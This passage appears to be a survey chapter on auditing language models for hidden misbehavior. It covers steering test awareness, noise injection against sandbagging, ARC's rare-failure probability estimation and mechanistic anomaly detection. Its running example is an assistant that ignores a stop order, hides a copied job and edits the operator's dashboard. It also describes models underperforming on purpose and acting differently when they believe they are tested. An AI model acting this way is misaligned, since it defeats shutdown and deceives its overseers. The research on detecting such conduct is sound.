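Suppressing test awareness doubled Qwen3's rate, a concern for anyone who had relied on its tests. The other two models became somewhat safer, perhaps because a model that treats a task as only a test also treats it as less harmful. But increasing test awareness also raised Qwen3's rate slightly, and Abdelnabi and Salem allowed edits toward "not a test" to be up to five times as strong as edits toward "test". They compared each edited model with the unedited one but not with a model given random edits of equal strength, so it's hard to say how much of the doubling comes from a change in whether Qwen3 treated the situation as a test and how much from damage to the model.

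### When the edit misses the belief

An edit can also fail to remove a model's belief that it is being tested, so a model that would misbehave in real use passes the audit. To find out how often this happens, researchers need a model whose belief they can observe. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to build one in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a company whose models add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained the model not to mention tests or the sign in its written reasoning. The sign in the final answer therefore shows, for each prompt, whether the model has recognized a test.

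They steered the model toward "deployed" at six layers with a contrast vector, choosing a strength that didn't reduce performance. For comparison, they left the activations alone and added a statement to the prompt, either that the model was deployed or that this was not an evaluation. These are the shares of answers with the sign on five sets of test questions:

| Test | Unedited | Steered toward "deployed" | Told it is deployed | Told it is not an evaluation |
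|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 90.6% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9% | 79.1% | 97.9% | 0.5% |
| BBH | 63.2% | 37.9% | 61.0% | 0.9% |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7% | 0.2% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| HarmBench | 5.0% | 0.2% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Steering nearly eliminated the sign on HarmBench, where it was already rare, but left it on nine in ten MMLU answers. An auditor who had checked the vector only on HarmBench would have thought it worked. The last column is a useful control because it shows that the model could stop using the sign on MMLU. If the audited model had also tended to misbehave when it saw no indication of a test, a clean result on MMLU under steering would have been very weak evidence of good behavior.

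The comparison also suggests that auditors can choose the wrong belief to edit. "This is not an evaluation" was much more effective than "you are deployed". Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model may still be under evaluation. For the assistant, the relevant belief might be different from both, such as "the operator can no longer undo what I do".

A plain sentence worked better than the edit, which counts slightly against the whole approach. But this model had no reason to doubt the sentence, and a model looking out for tests would have reason to. The sign is also a trained habit that the model attaches mostly to obvious cues, such as the format of exam questions.

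An edit may not remove a model's unspoken belief that it is being tested. Mowshowitz reports that steering Opus 4.6 made it mention tests less often but may not have had much effect on whether it recognized them silently. Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap in six other models. Their vector separated test prompts from ordinary ones fairly well, but on individual prompts it was hardly related to whether the model mentioned a test. In four of the six models, its strongest correlation with such mentions was lower than the strongest one for random directions. Steering toward "test" still raised the average score for such mentions by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale in several models, so a direction can change what a model does even if it isn't the one the model normally relies on.

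Pushing harder doesn't solve this, because it also moves the activations in unrelated directions. Suppose the auditors' vector has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction that carries the assistant's belief, so that each unit of push moves the activations 0.3 units along that direction. If changing the belief takes 3 units, a push of 5 moves the activations only 1.5 units along it and fails. A push of 10 changes the belief, but also moves the activations about 9.5 units in directions unrelated to it, which may itself cause misbehavior. With a poor vector, the auditors therefore have to choose between failing to change the belief and risking misbehavior caused by the edit. The model may also react to the editing itself, since *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) found that models can learn to notice an added vector.

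### Adding noise to find withheld abilities

Some audits need no vector at all. Before releasing a model, developers often test whether it has dangerous abilities, and a model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Doing badly on purpose takes some extra machinery on top of the ability itself. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that random damage would sometimes break that machinery first. Damage very seldom makes an honest model better at mathematics, so a large improvement would be a sign of sandbagging. (This logic doesn't carry over to the instruction to stop. If the assistant ignores it after random damage, the damage is the obvious explanation.)

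They added random noise to the weights at 100 levels, repeated this with five different sets of noise, and divided the best score by the score without noise. In all 17 model-test pairs that they compared statistically, this ratio was significantly higher for models instructed to do badly than for the same models instructed to do well. The smallest gap was 1.18 against 1.07, and the largest was 10.3 against 1.03. They also tested Mistral Large without telling it to do badly, but gave it a note saying that developers would not deploy a model that was too good at arithmetic. Without noise, it solved about two-thirds of 30 school problems. With some of the noise, it solved all 30 and no longer mentioned the note.

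Their control, the same model doing its best, is weaker than it looks because a model that already answers 93% of questions correctly can't have a ratio above 1.075, regardless of the noise. That is the ratio they report for the Mistral control. For the ratio of 10.3, the score without noise must have been below 10%, while guessing among four answers gives 25%. Noise that destroyed all the model's knowledge and left it guessing would therefore have given a ratio of at least 2.5. A score so far below chance is suspicious even without any noise. A better control is an honest model that does equally badly because it lacks the ability or hasn't been prompted well.

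Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, came closer to that comparison. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI built models to be hard to catch, and another team tried to find the sandbaggers. Afterward, the researchers added noise to the two sandbagging models. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant, but scores often rose in both cases, sometimes even after the researchers had supplied the password that switched off the sandbagging. They concluded that noise doesn't distinguish sandbagging from an honest model that could do better. A null result is no more informative, because noise may have damaged the ability as much as the mechanism that hid it. Retraining on one correct example restored both models' full ability on the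 sandbagged tasks, but it also improved some honest models.

### Searching without naming the belief

To build a contrast vector, auditors must guess which belief matters. They can avoid this guess by using a sparse autoencoder to find directions that the network itself uses. This is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild the activations from a small number of recurring features. Anthropic used one to compare versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from different points in training, looking for features that had become more active on tests of misbehavior. One of these features represented "fake or suspicious content", and suppressing it had some of the strongest effects in the longer audits.

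*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* shows how easily such a search produces false alarms. In one sandbagging model, a feature for acknowledging possibly incorrect information was more active during tests than when the password was present. But in the original, honest model, the most active feature during the same tests was one for refusing unethical requests, although the model refused nothing. Taylor and colleagues suggest suppressing or steering with a suspicious feature to see whether performance changes. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a similar search to separate a vector into components. It trains a sparse autoencoder on many individual differences between two sets of activations, then steers with each resulting direction to find out what it does. If suppressing a vector for "this is a test" made the assistant misbehave, this method might show whether the vector had also contained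 something about obedience.

The more directions auditors try, the more will change behavior for irrelevant reasons. If suppressing 1% of unrelated directions makes the assistant ignore its operator, a search over 1,000 of them will find about ten. The auditors can test those ten on fresh scenarios and run the same search on a model they trust for comparison. If the search finds nothing, that result applies only to the directions they tried. The assistant might still rely on a direction that the autoencoder missed, or on several that have an effect only together.

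## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to sample

The audits in the previous section can only detect failures that someone's prompts or edits trigger. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization that Paul Christiano directs, wants to calculate how likely a failure is without producing one. Anyone who knows how dice work can calculate that the chance of rolling ten sixes in a row is about one in 60 million, without ever rolling them. ARC hopes to calculate a network's chance of failure from its weights in a similar way.

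The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) considers a model M, which takes action M(x) on input x; a catastrophe detector C, which returns 1 if that action would be catastrophic and 0 if not; and a distribution D, from which inputs are drawn at random. The goal is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D. For our assistant, x is everything it has read up to an instruction to stop, M(x) is the set of commands it issues next, and C returns 1 if those commands keep the job running anywhere.

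D serves as a pseudo-input. The probability of catastrophe on D is the P(fail | α) that Hubinger left to an overseer's judgment, and ARC expects its methods to provide the relaxations that relaxed adversarial training needs. The adversary only has to find a distribution that contains a bad input, not the input itself. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, gives the example of a model that misbehaves once it believes the year is 2032. Testers can't write convincing newspapers from 2032 because they don't know details such as who will be president. But they can fill in every detail they are unsure of at random and hope that a tiny fraction of the results would convince the model. Even if they never sample one of those newspapers, a good enough estimate of the probability of catastrophe would still account for them.

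### What the detector has to do

A useful detector C must have a reasonable chance of catching everything the developers would consider a catastrophe. Developers must also be able to find a useful model M that almost never sets it off. And C must be a definite calculation, such as another neural network, so that researchers can analyze M followed by C as one larger network. ARC assumes that developers can run C during training but not on every output in use. If they could run it on every output, they could often just block whatever it flagged.

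Nobody knows how to build such a detector. ARC's default plan is to use a weaker AI system, trusted by the developers, to examine each action. This system would get more time than M had, question M about each part of the action, run its own experiments, and flag whatever it didn't understand. But if M is much more capable, it may find catastrophic actions that the weaker system can't recognize. Even a small chance of recognition would help, since it would raise the estimated probability of catastrophe above a safe model's. If the chance is zero and M knows it, a deceptive M can do harm while its estimate stays as low as a safe model's.

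The detector can also be wrong in the other direction. The weaker system might flag some harmless actions, just as image classifiers misread some pictures that look ordinary to people. Suppose a benign assistant produces such actions once in a million inputs, and a deceptive one does the same but also misbehaves once in a billion. The two estimates would be 0.000001 and 0.000001001, which no realistic method could tell apart.

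ARC hopes to use mechanistic anomaly detection to strengthen the detector, by checking whether an action looks harmless because it is harmless or because M selected it to look harmless. ARC has put little work into detectors so far, because it thinks the estimation is more likely to fail.

### Following a distribution through the network

ARC's simplest method describes the whole distribution of inputs with a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, and calculates how each layer changes that description without running the network on any individual input. The description consists of a list of averages, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together.

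A typical layer first multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights, W. This step is easy, because a Gaussian stays Gaussian:

μ′ = Wμ and Σ′ = WΣWᵀ

The layer then applies a nonlinear function to each activation separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. The result is no longer Gaussian, so the method substitutes the Gaussian with the same averages and covariances. It repeats both steps for each subsequent layer until it reaches the output of C.

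One ReLU unit is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose its input z follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0, variance 1 and density φ(z). Negative values of z contribute nothing to the output, so:

mean of output = ∫₀^∞ z·φ(z) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

mean of squared output = ∫₀^∞ z²·φ(z) dz = 1/2

variance of output = 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341

Suppose a unit in the next layer adds the outputs of two such units. The mean of the sum is 0.798 however their inputs are related, but the variance is 0.682 if the inputs are independent and 1.364 if both units receive the same z. The method therefore has to track covariances.

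The substitution also loses information. The real output is never negative, while a Gaussian with mean 0.399 and variance 0.341 is negative about 25% of the time. The error is much worse for rare values. The real output exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, but under the Gaussian this probability is about 0.000004, more than 300 times too low. Wide networks reduce the problem because each unit adds up hundreds of outputs from the previous layer, and a sum of many loosely related numbers is close to Gaussian. But the approximation is still least reliable for rare values, and the probability of catastrophe depends on them.

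ARC also suggests describing the activations as a sum of many independent features, each with its own distribution of strengths. An algorithm would choose the features that best fit the activations overall. A feature for lethality could matter most for catastrophes, but the algorithm might not learn it because it might be almost useless for describing ordinary behavior. ARC considers it a major open question how to measure fit in a way that gives such features enough weight.

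### Twenty features and one common cause

Suppose the detector flags an action only if it is "too large" in 20 specific directions at once. By studying M, researchers find one feature for each direction, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active together is:

(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

Sampling cannot directly measure a probability this small, but a few thousand samples are enough to learn that each feature is active about 1% of the time. This example, from ARC, shows what knowledge of a network's structure could add to testing.

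The estimate's main weakness is that it assumes the features are independent. Suppose one condition, present in one input in a million, switches on all 20 features. The true probability of catastrophe is then about 10⁻⁶, which is 10³⁴ times the estimate, and the company should expect about one catastrophe per million uses.

The mistake would be hard to detect in ordinary data. The condition accounts for only one in 10,000 of the times a given feature is active, so the correlation between two features is about 0.0001, and distinguishing that from zero would take roughly 100 million samples. Even if the researchers knew every pairwise correlation exactly, including them in a Gaussian model would raise the estimate by less than a factor of ten, because nearly all of the common cause's effect is on the 20 features together rather than on pairs.

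ARC gives another example of this weakness. Let h be a function that looks random and returns 1 on half of all inputs. The first layer of a network computes h(x) and passes both x and h(x) to the second layer. The second layer computes h(x) again from x and returns 1 if the two values agree, which they always do. If h is too complicated to analyze, the layer-by-layer method estimates the probability of agreement as 0.5. It treats the two values as independent coin flips because, by the second layer, it has no record of how the first value was computed.

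Modeling all the layers together might solve this, but the model of the activations must then either exclude or include combinations that no input produces. If it excludes them, it can't give a catastrophe any probability until someone shows that a catastrophic input exists, and ARC wanted to avoid having to search for one. If it includes them, it will give wrong estimates for any network that checks its own consistency, because it will predict that checks which always pass sometimes fail. ARC therefore suspects that the estimate should come from summary quantities, such as averages of products of activations, even if no real distribution has exactly those values. The sum-of-squares method described earlier uses averages of this kind.

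### Deception as a common cause

A deceptive assistant's decision to defy its operator is this kind of common cause. An assistant told to stop a job could ignore the instruction, copy the job to another machine and hide the copy. An honest assistant would have to make a bizarre series of mistakes to do all three, but a deceptive one might do them as soon as it concluded that it was safe.

ARC sees this as a reason for optimism. Catastrophic actions are complex, so a benign system almost never takes one by accident, while a deceptive system sometimes takes one deliberately. In the example with 20 features, the probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰ for the benign model and 10⁻⁶ for the deceptive one. An estimator could be off by a factor of a billion on each and still tell them apart. But it has to account for the common cause, because an estimator that assumes the features are independent would give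 both models 10⁻⁴⁰.

D must also include inputs that trigger the decision. ARC argues that even a model that is extremely good at recognizing tests will occasionally mistake one for real use, and that a good estimate would reflect this. The argument works for a model that weighs many hints about its situation, but not for one triggered only by a factor of RSA-2048. If D generates 1,024-bit numbers at random, only about one in 10³⁰⁸ will be a factor, so even a perfect estimate of the failure probability would be negligible.

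ARC acknowledges that its distributions won't catch every case of this kind. It hopes eventually to understand upcoming inputs "as well as the AI system" does, so that the estimate includes any information the model has about a future opportunity. Hilton also suggests defining D indirectly. For example, D could be the set of inputs that a hash function maps to a long string of zeros, and the estimator would analyze that set without anyone producing a member of it. For our assistant, D could be inputs that contain two numbers whose product is RSA-2048. This would bring the method very close to Christiano's original pseudo-inputs, but no existing estimator can handle such a definition for a trained network.

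### Tests on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several methods on a task where the true probabilities could be found. It used three small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. The event standing in for a catastrophe was the model ranking one particular token, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. The inputs came from eight simple distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, Spanish text fragments, and capital letters after the words "He screamed". Each distribution chose every token independently of the others.

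To get the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each method to the computation needed for 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost never produce the event even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the failure more common. To correct for this, each observed failure is multiplied by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of the input under D. In the earlier example, the supplier's signed message appears once in 100,000 uses and makes the assistant ignore 90% of instructions to stop. If testers could include such a message in half of their tests, they would see failures in 45% of all tests. Each failure would count for 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, and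 the estimate would be 0.45 × 0.00002, or nine in a million. This is the true probability, and a few hundred tests would be enough to get close to it, provided the testers could produce the signed message.

The other two methods modeled the activations. The better one took each sample's activations just before the output and split them into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This gives n² combinations from n samples, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536. The simpler method fitted a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

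The two versions of importance sampling performed best on average, followed by the recombination method and then the Gaussian method, which was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. The version of importance sampling that adjusted each input token separately worked best on the smaller models, while the version that could find combinations of tokens did better on the larger ones.

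Although the activation methods did worse than importance sampling in this experiment, Wu and Hilton still preferred to develop them, for two good reasons. Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, so training a model to lower the estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training. Importance sampling would also fail on a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, because nobody can find an input with a chosen hash. Treating the function as random still gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability of that hash.

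The ranking also depends on the error measure. Wu and Hilton's measure penalizes an estimate that is ten times too low almost five times as heavily as one that is ten times too high, and it is infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton avoided the infinities by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true answers, which a developer with a real model wouldn't have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a measure that stays finite at zero. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them. The recombination method never returned zero but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

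Parulekar and Liu also tried a new method on the same three models. It searches the activations in stages, each time keeping the states that come closest to producing the target token and exploring around them. If a tenth of the states pass each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. On a measure that treats errors in both directions about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. On a measure that penalizes underestimates much more, recombination did best because it tends to guess high. Someone auditing for catastrophes might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate, but its estimates aren't upper bounds. The new method draws its states from a distribution fitted to the activations, and Parulekar and Liu trace some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails.

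### The matching sampling principle

After these experiments, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) went back to simpler networks and set itself a clearer standard. If a network's output has variance V, the average of N random runs has an expected squared error of V/N. *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that some mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well in about the time those runs take. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. The estimator may use an "explanation" of the network's structure that is, roughly, no longer than the list of weights. The explanation is written for an algorithm, so people wouldn't necessarily understand it.

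As stated, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, c, which works like a question. The same explanation has to support good estimates on average over randomly chosen values of c, and c has too many possible values for the explanation to list every answer.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and a simple analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator has to give 100/2ⁿ, because it has checked only 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs and has found no reason for the others to be similar. This would be perverse for most purposes,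 but people who generalize from the cases they have seen can be fooled by a deceptively aligned model that does well on tests. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator can give 1 once it has that explanation.

ARC aims only to match sampling because some networks contain a lot of detail that has no explanation, and for those networks an estimator can do little better than check cases. ARC expects to do much better when a network has structure that the estimator can use. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, about three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, whose product is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples.

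Good explanations could always exist without anyone being able to find them. In the version of the principle meant for practical use, a second algorithm monitors training and builds the explanation as the network learns, using at most about as much computation as the training itself. ARC would consider it well worth doubling the computation used for training to avoid a catastrophe.

### Wide networks with random weights

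In May 2026, ARC showed that, for one class of networks, it could estimate a network's average output more efficiently than sampling does. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, plain stacks of the layers described above. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of the 2024 experiments.) Each estimate was for a particular network whose weights were given. The weights were random, as they are before training, and the inputs were Gaussian.

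Their method, cumulant propagation, extends the Gaussian calculation. Cumulants are a series of quantities that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and higher are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how a distribution differs from a Gaussian. For the single ReLU unit above, the third cumulant is about 0.33, and its positive sign reflects the longer tail on the right. Given a maximum order K, the method computes the cumulants up to that order at each layer from those at the previous layer.

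Much of this was already known. Formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU unit go back at least to 1999, and Christiano and two colleagues had introduced cumulant propagation in 2022. The advance was working out which errors shrink as the network gets wider. The covariance between two different activations is small in a wide network, so approximating it roughly adds little error. An activation's own variance doesn't shrink with width, so the method has to treat it much more carefully. With this and one other correction, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of units in each layer. Without these corrections, the error doesn't fall as the network gets wider.

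For a network of width n, sampling takes on the order of n²/ε² steps to reach a squared error of about ε², while the best version of cumulant propagation takes on the order of n/ε². Cumulant propagation is therefore faster by a factor of n, ignoring constants. Wu and colleagues proved this for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, and for error targets below a certain size. Their experiments used ReLU networks.

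At a width of 256 with four hidden layers, the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the computation to reach the same accuracy. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order, although the theory predicts that it would do better again in wider networks. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and in running time the method was often slower than sampling because ARC had made no serious effort to optimize the code.

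The most relevant test for failures too rare to sample replaced the last nonlinear function with one that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability of a rare event. With about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, cumulant propagation estimated probabilities around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. Such probabilities are 100 times too small for that many samples to detect. The method remained more accurate than all the alternatives down to probabilities of around two in 100 million. Its advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer, as a worst-case guarantee would need.

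Developers could also train a network using such estimates. Mechanistic training lowers an average loss calculated from the network's weights instead of measured on examples. Ordinary training may never encounter a dangerous event with a tiny probability and an enormous loss, but the estimate could include it from the start.

Wu and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, with four hidden layers in each. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights, and the smaller network's weights stop being random as it learns.

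### Trained networks remain out of reach

No method yet does this for the kind of network anyone would deploy. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The missing inductive step is to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. The existing method starts from a Gaussian and tracks the simplest departures from it, but training can make particular complicated departures important. The common cause behind the 20 features is an extreme case, because it hardly shows in the second-order cumulants and the experiments went no higher than the fourth order.

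The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also studied very small trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* contains networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC examined three of them closely and fully understood the smallest but not the largest.

*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) announced Christiano's return as the organization's executive director. In the comments, he wrote that ARC could not yet produce the explanations it wants "even for the simplest networks", and that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone. A commenter replied that they had a tool that calculates the exact accuracy of several of these networks from their weights, including one with 432 parameters, but the code was private. Even if the tool works as described, it would be far from handling a network with billions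 of parameters.

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest to predict the average outputs of networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers, the depth at which ARC's own method had begun to struggle. The weights are again random, but AIcrowd, which organizes the contest with ARC, describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal.

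Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

### Objections from a former ARC researcher

David Matolcsi, who had worked on these problems at ARC, doubts that they can be solved. His first objection, in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), is that the important correlations may be in the world and not in the network. Suppose an AI model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three occurring together is (2/10,000)³, or about eight in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones, and if the three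 properties always went together, the probability would be two in 10,000. The network's weights need not contain any information about which estimate is closer to the truth.

At the time, ARC's answer was that its estimates only need to reflect what the model knows about such correlations. Matolcsi considered this a reasonable position on deception, since a model that plans around an opportunity must have some idea of how likely it is. But it makes the estimates much less useful for predicting accidental misbehavior, because the model probably has no idea how often that will happen. Matolcsi had also spent a year at ARC without working out exactly what "knowing as much as the model" means. If it means extracting the probability that a scheming model uses in its planning, then the method has to read a belief that the model is hiding, and following distributions through layers doesn't obviously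 help with that.

Developers could instead use the estimate only as a number to lower in training, without treating it as a real probability. Matolcsi thought this was promising, especially with simpler tools than ARC has in mind. But someone would still have to describe distributions of realistic inputs on which the model might misbehave, without being able to name a single such input. Training could also lower the number by exploiting errors in the estimator, without making the model safer. The training signal from a trigger as improbable as the factors of RSA-2048 would be too weak to distinguish from noise.

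Matolcsi worried most that the estimates might be impossible. One example is estimating the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from the dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in an enormous number of unlikely ways, and Matolcsi couldn't see how anyone would add up their probabilities. When Matolcsi wrote this, ARC's main experimental result was the one in which importance sampling beat ARC's preferred kind of method.

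That last point is now partly out of date. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer, who helped produce the random-network result, writes that much of what ARC now considers central doesn't appear in Matolcsi's posts. The result shows that a mechanistic estimate can beat sampling by a wide margin, which was in doubt in 2025, but not that anyone could answer the question about ChatGPT.

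For real-world data, Winer proposes treating the model and the world differently. Training has optimized the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, so the estimator can't assume that the model's untested behavior resembles its tested behavior. Nothing has optimized the world to fool anyone, so the estimator can learn about the inputs from samples. For example, if the inputs follow a Gaussian with an unknown mean, researchers can estimate the mean from data and then calculate the network's average output mechanistically. The proposal seems right about what to distrust, but it doesn't settle the case of the three properties, since a sample of 10,000 prompts in which each property appears twice provides very little evidence about how often all three coincide. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

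For trained networks, ARC plans to watch structure form during training and pass it to the estimator as advice. Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and says it would be "a huge red flag" if ARC kept failing to find one it can solve. Winer's overview has no specific answer to the RSA-2048 objection, and it leaves open how to make the estimator robust enough to train against.

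### Extrapolating from sampled queries

Another approach is to assume that unseen cases resemble sampled ones and extrapolate from the samples. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, Jones and colleagues (2025) take a modest number of queries and measure the probability that each produces a certain behavior over repeated runs of the model. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to forecast how the risk grows when the model handles many more queries.

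Suppose the worst of 1,000 sampled queries has a one in 100 million chance of making the assistant ignore an instruction to stop. The worst of 10,000 has a one in ten million chance, and the worst of 100,000 has a one in a million chance. If the worst probability keeps growing tenfold with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 100 million queries will have a one in 1,000 chance. The company could make this forecast before any tester had seen a failure.

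Such small probabilities are hard to measure even for individual queries, but steering can help. Parulekar and Liu report that Angell and colleagues (2026) edit a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the unedited model would give them. Unlike in the audits of test recognition, the edited model doesn't have to behave as the original does in use, because importance sampling corrects for the difference.

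Developers can apply extrapolation to trained models now because, unlike ARC's program, it relies on a model's outputs and doesn't require an explanation of its weights. It suits failures that become gradually more likely as queries become more unusual, as many accidental failures and jailbreaks probably do. But it depends on the trend continuing. If the trigger is something like the factors of RSA-2048, the chance of failure is practically zero on every query the company can sample, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

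## Defining when an output is produced for the usual reason

If the factors of RSA-2048 ever appear in the assistant's input, a monitor can examine what the assistant does with them. Christiano proposed such a monitor in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu of ARC. The monitor checks whether each output has the same internal causes as the model's good behavior on a trusted set, which is data where developers know or assume the model behaves normally. Christiano expected recognizing an attack as it happens to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in advance.

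Most of the difficulty is in saying what it means for two outputs to have the same cause.

### The diamond in the vault

Suppose a diamond sits in a vault full of cameras, and an AI model is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner gives the model various plans for protecting the diamond and picks one for which the model predicts that the diamond will still be visible. The predicted images may show what looks like the diamond because nobody took it, or because a thief swapped it for a fake or tampered with the cameras. The images may be identical in all these cases, so the owner can't use them to tell the good plans from the bad ones.

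The computation behind the images should differ, though. To predict what the cameras will show after a theft, the model has to work out in some form that the thief left a fake. (The "ELK" in Christiano's title stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting at what a model knows when its outputs don't reveal it.)

In a model that simulates physics in detail, the diamond normally looks the same from one frame to the next because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps it for a fake between two frames, the picture still doesn't change, but only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. Even a replica that matched the diamond atom for atom would have a different explanation. The atoms of an undisturbed diamond stay in place because small jolts can't dislodge them, while the swap is a huge disturbance carefully engineered to leave everything looking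 the same. Christiano thinks it may be impossible to steal the diamond and have it stay on camera for the normal reason. If someone did manage it, one could plausibly define what they did as "not stealing the diamond".

The company's operators have the same problem. After they tell the assistant to stop, their dashboard shows no job running. Normally this is because the job has ended, but they would see the same thing if the assistant had edited the dashboard or moved the job to a machine the dashboard doesn't cover.

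### Ordinary inputs with unusual causes

Xu compared the idea to quality control in a 2023 interview with the podcast host Filan. A factory that can't define a bad widget can still measure every widget and reject those that are several standard deviations from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same test to the reasoning behind an output instead of the output itself.

Mechanistic anomaly detection therefore differs from looking for strange inputs. The normal mechanism can also handle an unusual input. For example, an operator might type the instruction to stop in a language the assistant has rarely seen, and the assistant might recognize it and end the job in the usual way. The supplier's signed message from the earlier example is the opposite case, because it looks like any other signed message but makes the assistant ignore its operator.

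Christiano states the problem in terms of a function f that combines the model with some property of its output, such as "the diamond will appear safe". On the trusted data, f varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the monitor has to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from whatever made f vary on the trusted data, and how much comes from something new.

Researchers can test such a monitor on many everyday language model outputs. A character in a story may scream because the model represents the character as scared or as excited. A character may answer a factual question wrong because the model lacks the information, or because the model predicts that the character wouldn't know the answer. A monitor that has seen many cases with one cause should be able to pick out the first case with the other.

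In a talk titled *Heuristic Arguments*, ARC's Eric Neyman gave two reasons to do more than record a model's activations on trusted data and flag new activations that look unusual. Some directions in the activations influence behavior much more than others, and what makes a case anomalous may not be a linear function of the activations. Suppose three activations are each +1 or −1, and on trusted data their product is always +1, with the four possible combinations equally common. A new case produces −1, +1 and +1. Their product is −1, which never occurs in the trusted data, but each value and each pair of values looks ordinary, because every pair occurs in a quarter of the trusted cases. ARC plans to find the features that explain why the model performs well, which might include such a product, and look for outliers among those.

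### What an explanation would have to be

Christiano wants an explanation of the model's accurate predictions that derives them from the weights and inputs, without mentioning how the weights came about. Explaining that developers trained the model to be accurate doesn't help a monitor, because that explanation applies equally to every output.

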